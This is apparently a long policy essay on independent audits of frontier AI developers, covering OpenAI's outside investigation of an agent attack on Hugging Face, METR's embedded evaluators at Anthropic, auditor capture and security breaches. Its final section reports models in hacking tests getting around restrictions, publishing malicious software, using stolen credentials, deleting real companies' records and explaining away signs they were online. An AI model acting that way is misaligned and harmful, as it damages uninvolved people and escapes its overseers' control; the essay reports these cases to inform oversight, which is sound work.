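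OpenAI was generous within those limits. Wijk and colleagues had planned two days on site, but when they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and ended with about 1,300. They also talked in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

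The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 of free API credits, which pay for queries to OpenAI's models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) mentions these credits when discussing the state's plans to certify evaluators. Credits can't pay anyone's salary, so they are a weaker inducement than cash. But the investigators could not have analysed so much material in the time without them, and OpenAI also had to raise their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An investigator in this position depends on the company for the resources to analyse the evidence as well as for the evidence itself.

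OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

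OpenAI's comments also led the investigators to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Even if the investigators were free to reject them, these comments are closer to editorial control than to redaction, because a change in emphasis can alter a reader's impression without removing any facts. Publishing the company's comments alongside the report would be more transparent.

### When an evaluator disagrees

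METR was much blunter with Anthropic in its May 2026 review, which accepted the company's conclusion about the risk from automated research but found the evidence inadequate. Besides criticizing Anthropic's staff survey, METR objected that the argument left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it, which might also contribute to a catastrophe.

METR published two versions of this review. The original assessed the report as METR received it, and the other assessed the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended reading the original and promised a further review if the final changes affected its opinion. If METR had published only the updated version, Anthropic could have corrected the report without readers learning how weak the first argument was.

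METR used some non-public material for this review, but the argument it judged was public. METR could have made much of its criticism without Anthropic's help, and Anthropic could not have made its report private again by withdrawing from the review. The criticism also harmed Anthropic less than it might have, because METR accepted the conclusion.

Shlegeris distinguishes assessments based on facts that readers can see from those based on private facts that the assessor doesn't state. He calls relying on private facts "evidence-laundering", but doesn't mean it as an insult, because it lets a company prove something without publishing its secrets. Readers can't check these private facts and have to trust the auditor's conclusion, so the auditor's independence matters most where a developer has given it the most confidential access.

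### Auditors and polluters in Gujarat

Factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence that these arrangements change what auditors report. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Most of the plants made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant would cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but the average price was only about 24,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

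*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system over two years. The researchers randomly placed about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

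Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. Repeat checks found that 59% of the readings were over it. The auditors' favourite result was a narrow pass, which would look less suspicious than a perfect one. The table gives the share of particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit:

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
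|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced such reports by about 80%, though some continued, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the cuts coming from the dirtiest plants.

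Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time (nine in the first year and fifteen in the second). When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules, they still found more truthful reports under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from finding more honest auditors. This is a problem for anyone who relies on an AI evaluator mainly because its staff are honest.

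Gujarat had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Nearly a third of readings were still false. Such rules seem to do little when the plant chooses the auditor and nobody repeats the measurements.

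The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors who are paid more but not checked can still take side payments, and those who are checked but not randomly assigned still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. If the fee is too low, an assigned auditor can't afford to do the work. A developer that adopted only the pooled payment could not count on getting the same result.

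AI evaluators would also be harder to check than factory auditors. A second auditor can measure the same chemical at a factory a few days later, but no instrument measures whether a model is hiding its goals. A second team could more easily check other results, by rerunning a sample of hacking tests or rereading a sample of transcripts to see whether the evaluator described them fairly.

Checkers would also have fewer chances to catch a dishonest evaluator than a dishonest auditor. If they repeat 20% of readings at random, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of those checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An evaluator who writes three misleading reports a year would face only a 49% chance if checkers reviewed one report in five. With so few reports, checkers would need to review most of them, or many separate results within each.

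Finally, plants had a reason to care what the auditors wrote. In the year before the experiment, the state regulator had ordered utilities disconnected at about a tenth of them. Truthful reports about a lab may change its behaviour much less if nobody has the power to act on them.

### Paying from a common pool

Koivula and Tlaie propose an arrangement for AI that resembles the one in Gujarat. Leading companies would each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. Koivula and Tlaie put each company's contribution for 2025 at roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

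Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment, though it is paying Accenture directly for now. Its planned investment there averages at least $200 million a year, four times the highest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie suggest. At least for the richest labs, having to give up the choice of auditor is therefore a bigger obstacle to pooled payment than the money.

A pooled fund makes an auditor less dependent on any one company, but still dependent on the industry. If the labs controlled the fund's board, an auditor could safely offend any one of them but might hesitate to report that they had all made the same mistake. It would help if the law set the labs' contributions, or if the labs couldn't dismiss the board. Koivula and Tlaie would also accept charitable donations, which would make the fund less dependent on the labs.

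A report that California published in November 2026 recommends that the state consider a more direct solution, which is to assign auditors to companies itself. The report also suggests a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, according to CalMatters. Investigators who could use such a service would need fewer credits from the company they were investigating, although they might still need the company's help to run its models.

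Assignment works best when there are many qualified auditors. Gujarat had dozens of firms that could measure smoke, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks. A random choice from a long list could send a company an auditor who doesn't understand the subject. The state could instead choose at random from a short list for each kind of risk. A developer could object to an auditor if it published its reasons.

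Rules on conflicts of interest are easier to adopt. California's new law AB 1405 bars auditors from taking on a covered audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the company for the subject of the audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. These rules might have stopped Arthur Andersen, but they would do little about the soft pressure that Saurous described, because an evaluator with no financial interest in a lab can still need the lab to grant it access again.

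In a letter of September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators urged companies to use evaluators with full editorial control and to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. A developer that dropped one critical evaluator would still have to deal with the others. But several evaluators could compete to be the most agreeable, so editorial control is as important as the number of evaluators.

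### What the law requires so far

Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring independent audits. A law signed on 6 July 2026 requires annual audits, starting in January 2028, of developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Auditors will check whether each developer follows its own safety framework. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will get the full reports, and the public will get redacted summaries, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Redaction does less harm here because the regulator can still see the secrets a developer keeps from the public.

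California regulates auditors but does not yet require audits. To address opponents' concerns, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 from the state's 2025 AI safety law, according to a California Assembly analysis. Two laws signed in September 2026 set up a registry of AI auditors and a voluntary system of state credentials. Starting in January 2029, anyone selling a covered AI audit in California must be registered.

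If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under the new credential system will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests courts may treat it as a point in the company's favour. This gives developers a reason to commission an audit, but also to look for a lenient auditor. Much will therefore depend on how strictly the state grants and withdraws credentials.

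The November report would go much further, with mandatory state standards and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed auditors would give regulators unredacted findings, and the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent or competent enough. The recommendations have no legal force, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* points out. On 1 December Governor Gavin Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week to prepare state agencies for new AI safety bills. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that one senator has proposed mandatory safety evaluations, but that the decision will largely fall to a new governor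 and Legislature.

No federal law requires independent audits of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would set national rules for audits and incident reports that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that one of the bill's sponsors had since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but that the text of that version had not appeared by late November.

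Another bill, introduced on 10 November, would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review before release, which could be extended by another 30 days. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the direction of AI policy is still unclear and that states may move faster.

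In the European Union, a code of practice under the AI Act describes when developers need an independent assessment (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Signing the code is voluntary, so it is weaker than the Illinois law in this respect.

### Would stricter terms keep auditors out?

Evaluators who insist on full independence may get no access. The investigators at OpenAI knew that a harsh report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident. They wrote that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their findings.

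The concern that strict terms will drive labs away is reasonable when access is voluntary. Suppose five labs each have ten serious problems that an evaluator could find. Under lenient terms, four labs take part and the evaluator publishes half of what it finds, so the public learns of 20 problems. Under strict terms, the evaluator publishes everything, so the public learns of 30 problems if three labs still take part and 20 if only two do. In this example, strict terms are better unless they drive away at least two of those four labs.

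The example makes strict terms look better than they are. The labs that refuse them are probably the ones with the most to hide, so losing one of those labs matters more than losing an average lab. A lenient evaluator also tells the company about problems the evaluator doesn't publish, and the company may fix some of them.

An evaluator could try to pressure companies into sharing information by giving low marks to those that refuse. Shlegeris describes how AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed so little. Some Google DeepMind staff then said they found the ratings less credible. A low mark for secrecy may be fair, but people who know more than the evaluator can easily dismiss it as ignorance. Reporting "refused to say" separately from "unsafe" would be clearer.

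A company can't refuse an assessment that the law requires, but it can do the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that assessments done only to satisfy a law can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes in a company. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that test voluntarily for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. They may both be right. An engineer who volunteers to explain a problem is more useful than one who answers only what the law requires, but a company that wants only good publicity won't ask its engineers to volunteer.

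The law could therefore set a minimum by requiring an audit, limiting the company's choice of auditor, and having the unredacted report sent to a regulator. Developers and evaluators could still agree to deeper investigations like the one at OpenAI, and evaluators could negotiate more firmly because one refusal would no longer leave the public without any audit.

Until such laws take effect, evaluators have to decide which terms to refuse. They can reasonably agree not to compare companies, because, as Shlegeris notes, such comparisons give developers more to lose by sharing private information. But they should keep editorial control, because if a developer can block the conclusion, readers of a favourable report can't know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

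## Outside evaluators working inside the company

Anthropic has let staff from its embedded evaluator, METR, gather evidence in Anthropic's offices, and has given up the power to block what METR publishes.

Developers used to bring in outside evaluators close to launch, after finishing most of the training, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. By then it is hard to find out how a model came to behave as it does. John Steidley of Palisade Research argues that if a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, evaluators need deep access to tell whether the developer trained it to do well on that test.

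Many researchers, including some at Apollo Research, think that permanent observers could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible, since one team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden activity weeks earlier. But an observer would have had to talk to that team and understand the activity better than OpenAI's own leaders did.

### What Anthropic promised and what it provided

On 12 September, Amodei pledged that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic permanently, have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and publish their findings without editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The company then spent a month negotiating what the pledge meant. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, to protect their trade secrets,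 but that Anthropic had recently become more open.

The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October come close to the pledge. METR's team of six can use internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

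Evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models (the design of the network itself). Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it, though it says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it, Clubic reported. Withholding it could matter a great deal, because a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would weaken every check that relies on the chain of thought. Evaluators would not know to ask about such a change unless they already suspected it.

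The six also work apart from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it prevents the people best placed to challenge the team's judgement from seeing its evidence.

METR is the only organisation with these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. SecureBio is in the lowest, where it does narrow reviews and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish.

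The results are harder to compare with the pledge than the terms are. In its list of publications up to 5 November, METR attributes none to the embedded team.

### METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research

Another METR project shows how much a company can remove from a report even when it can't block the conclusions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new models. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff studied data on training and computing power, saw test results for unreleased models, and interviewed employees, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

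METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

Access clearly mattered. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its model Haiku 5.5, while METR got 1.9 on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores because it could include newer models that nobody outside the company had seen. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

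METR also considered the most dramatic evidence it saw very weak. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that, in informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR discounted these estimates because employees had answered with little effort and because an individual's speed is not the same as the company's.

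Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, including the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR was allowed to disclose that its conclusions depended on missing evidence, and it included a table showing which key evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

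According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied, "We redacted a lot." He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. I don't have an easy answer to his argument.

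METR saw no major bottleneck likely to slow progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the project and has no confidence in that conclusion. Readers can't examine the evidence for themselves, which is a clear drawback of evaluating from inside the company.

McCandlish said that this project began well before the embedded evaluators arrived and is separate from their work. Whether the evaluators' reports will be fuller depends on how narrow the categories for redaction are. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of architecture. If those are the only categories, Anthropic could not make many of the same cuts to the evaluators' reports. If Anthropic can also redact anything that might help a competitor, the reports could have the same gaps.

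METR did publish some unwelcome findings. In a second report on the same day, it wrote that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold that its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to do this kind of checking. But news of rapid progress was not especially bad for a company about to sell shares, so this is a weak test of whether METR would publish something that seriously hurt its host.

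### OpenAI's dismissals and its four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge the day it appeared. The next month, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The company cited its rules on sensitive information, while Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak attributed the firings to their communication with outside evaluators.

All three had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Balesni wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and wrote that nobody had a good answer.

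The company's and the researchers' accounts could both be partly true. Someone might break a confidentiality rule to tell an evaluator something important, and the public doesn't know what the three shared or what they had permission to share.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. That week California sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements differ considerably:

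| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Relevant code and training data, records of training with the models' reasoning, and partly trained models | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses whom they interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
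| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and approved researchers | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

METR can set its own priorities within the one training run. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a broader review of the company's monitoring, but not on the review's scope. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include a look at how test results affect decisions to release a model.

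Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. It can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI chooses who is interviewed. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property, but not because it is unflattering. Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence from the reports on similar terms, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

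A stricter rule applies to conversations. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Suppose an engineer mentions that managers ignored an alarm, and no document records it. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could tell readers little more than that, and asking might reveal who had talked. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it would most benefit a company whose worst problems are never written down.

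Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded that they don't meet Altman's pledge. The assessors are there for short pilots, can't read the company's Slack messages and can speak only to certain people. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. The three dismissed researchers also see a retreat and say the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

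OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step. Narrow work can still be valuable, because METR may learn more about one training run from its full records than a team free to look anywhere would learn in months. But an assessor limited to an agreed subject can't easily follow a lead outside it. If Apollo found signs that a model outside its list was misbehaving, it would have to ask OpenAI for permission to investigate.

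### The accord and Amodei's proposed law

OpenAI says its agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. The accord calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator, who needn't work inside the company, so a signatory can comply by doing much less than Amodei and Altman promised.

Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators, although Google and Meta had already shared internal models with METR for its Frontier Risk Report.

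In November Amodei proposed that the law require embedded evaluators at frontier companies. The other four principles in his outline were risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the industry. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't think compliance should protect a company from lawsuits.

A law would matter even for a company that means to keep its pledge, since a new chief executive can drop a voluntary commitment. But a law might not guarantee a useful evaluation. Mowshowitz doubts that rules on audits would have much force, and complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping a separate policy. That may be a good argument for embedding evaluators, since someone inside the company could see which document its staff follow.

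### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic defends the comparison with bank examiners by arguing that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and they have legal authority to demand records. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, but it has the advantage of being able to publish its findings, whereas bank examiners generally keep theirs confidential.

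Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people can't audit a frontier lab. Employee-level access gives the team as many documents to read as an employee has, and the team also has to design its own tests.

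A small team's chance of finding a problem depends on how many records show it. Suppose six people can read a random tenth of the relevant records. They have a 10% chance of seeing a problem that shows up in only one record, and an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) if it shows up in 20. A small team could therefore find a widespread bad practice but would probably miss a single bad decision unless someone told them about it. AI can help with the reading, but Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that the AI agents they used for analysis often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. METR could probably afford a larger team, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

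Having enough examiners did not protect the banks from the 2008 financial crisis. Afterward, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described a culture in which supervisors deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. Supervisors put a high value on getting along with the banks because they needed information from them. Capture occurs when overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee, and one person Beim interviewed had seen it set in within three weeks.

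Banks could not take away those supervisors' legal powers or salaries. An evaluator who needs the company's invitation to get access has more reason to defer to the company, even if it pays them nothing.

### How long should an evaluator stay?

Long stays help evaluators understand a company. METR's view of the bottlenecks at Anthropic changed several times in 11 weeks, so a team that stayed only a few days would have left with an early view. For narrower jobs, a short visit can be enough. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, and a pair from METR and Redwood Research had similar success at OpenAI in the same time.

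An evaluator may become less willing to report problems while getting better at finding them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new team finds 20% of a company's serious problems and reports all of them. After a year it finds 60% and reports nine in ten of those, so the public hears of 54%. After three years it finds 70% but has come to see the company's side and reports only six in ten, so the public hears of 42%. A new team would soon do better. AI companies also change so quickly that an experienced evaluator's knowledge probably goes out of date sooner than a bank examiner's. This favours fairly frequent rotation, with a few people replaced at a time so that newcomers can learn from those who remain.

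Rotation helps keep evaluators from becoming friends with the company's staff, but it does much less about the deference Beim described, because a new team needs the company's information as much as the old one did. If capture can set in within three weeks, no practical rotation schedule is fast enough to prevent it. Giving evaluators a legal right to the information would address the cause more directly.

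Using several evaluators helps only if their work overlaps. OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different things, so one will rarely notice what another has left out. They also aren't fully independent, since two of Apollo's co-founders now work at Goodfire. OpenAI could ask two of the teams to answer the same question and publish both answers.

A right to report to government would also help with redactions. McCandlish's argument against revealing what was speeding up Anthropic's research applies mainly to competitors. It applies much less to a regulator who is bound to secrecy and could check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions. An evaluator could also tell the regulator if the company cut off its access after a critical report. But the supervisors Beim interviewed already worked for a public authority and still kept quiet, so evaluators should also keep the right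 to publish, if only to say that they have sent the regulator something it ought to act on.

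## The security risks of opening up to evaluators

Every outsider who can see a developer's secrets gives a thief one more person or computer to attack. This gives developers a real reason to limit access, though they can also use security as an excuse. They need to protect their model weights, their training methods, what they know about unreleased models, and their control over any model that someone else is testing.

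Anyone who gets the weights can run the model and train away its safeguards. Training methods are valuable too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that learned two years' worth of a lab's improvements could match its results with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. News of an unreleased model's abilities could help a rival plan or an investor trade, and it might show an attacker which safeguards are weak.

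### Which risks grow with deeper access

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert sort the dangers into seven categories. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts. The table gives their ratings for three of the kinds of access they consider. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, and a dash means they gave no rating.

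| Threat | What happens | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the model, or trains an imitation on its answers | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a hidden trigger | – | – | High |
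| Jailbreak | Someone gets past the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake makes secrets public | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's password or key | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the work ends, and someone exploits it | Medium | – | High |

Theft and accidental exposure become more serious when evaluators can read a model's internals, and manipulation becomes more serious when they can change them. Reconstruction depends most on access to training data, and the report rates the risk from that access as high. Stolen passwords are a medium risk for all three types of access, so a developer that allows only queries still has to guard against them. Hurel and colleagues also treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other threats.

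The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They don't measure how often evaluators cause leaks, and most of the report's examples don't involve evaluators. The closest example is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. That case is a strong argument against handing out copies of weights, but it provides little evidence about the risk of letting an evaluator use a model that stays on the developer's servers.

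### Two attacks on METR

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had put the app behind a login, but AI had written much of the code, and a flaw silently switched the login off. For several days anyone on the internet could reach the app. An attacker found it and took an API key, a code that lets software use a company's models and charge the use to an account. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000.

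METR (2026) reports that the key worked only for public models and that the researcher had no access to sensitive data. Nobody noticed partly because the developer had given METR the credits for free, and METR had no bill to check and no way to limit spending on the key. Its staff were also used to huge tests that produced odd error messages. Free credits can therefore make an evaluator less secure as well as more dependent on the developer.

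In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

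Around the same time, the website where METR publishes transcripts of its tests had a bug that could have let visitors read unpublished results from one of its databases. The database was supposed to cover only public models, but METR had mistakenly included some sensitive data. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or seen anything private. METR had taken that part offline when it first responded to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

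METR's most sensitive data includes outputs from private models, keys to models without safeguards, and developers' training methods and release dates. METR and its security consultants believe the attackers got none of it. In March that was because METR had kept the researcher away from sensitive material. In May it was partly luck, because the attackers could have reached the sensitive data.

METR has since hired a head of security and moved its public websites onto systems separate from its internal ones. It has also added spending alerts to its keys where possible.

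### How METR divides up its secrets

METR had described its confidentiality system in February 2026, a month before the theft. METR assigns information to six levels, from public to restricted within METR, and starts the names of documents and chat channels with the level. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can query it or see its answers, and they work with a private copy of METR's software.

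Much of the policy deals with everyday slips. A meeting's name may appear on the screen outside the room. If someone readily confirms that METR doesn't have access to one model, refusing to comment on the next may reveal that it does. Staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

The system limits how much any one leak can reveal only if people put information in the right compartment, and nobody had done that with the data in the transcript database. METR also had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers the design of an organisation's security controls on a particular date. A developer choosing an evaluator should also ask how the controls have worked over time.

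### Tests that reached real systems

Hurel and colleagues focus on what people might do with a developer's secrets and largely leave out the risk that a model will misbehave during a test. Three sets of incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 showed that such misbehavior can harm people with no connection to the test. All of them involved hacking tests in which models ran with reduced safeguards.

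| Models' developer | Who ran the test | How the models got online | Who was responsible for containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI, on its own systems | They got around its restrictions | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular | Someone had left a connection open by mistake | Anthropic and Irregular |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | AISI gave them access on purpose | AISI |

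The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI test, so keeping outsiders away would not have prevented it. Of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board, 93% came from a group that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running monitors on the test.

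After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. All three happened in environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Neither company checked the connection properly or watched the tests live. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

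In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, among test runs that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen login details to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

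In July Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. By September it had concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. One research model stopped attacking when it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, the model usually carried on.

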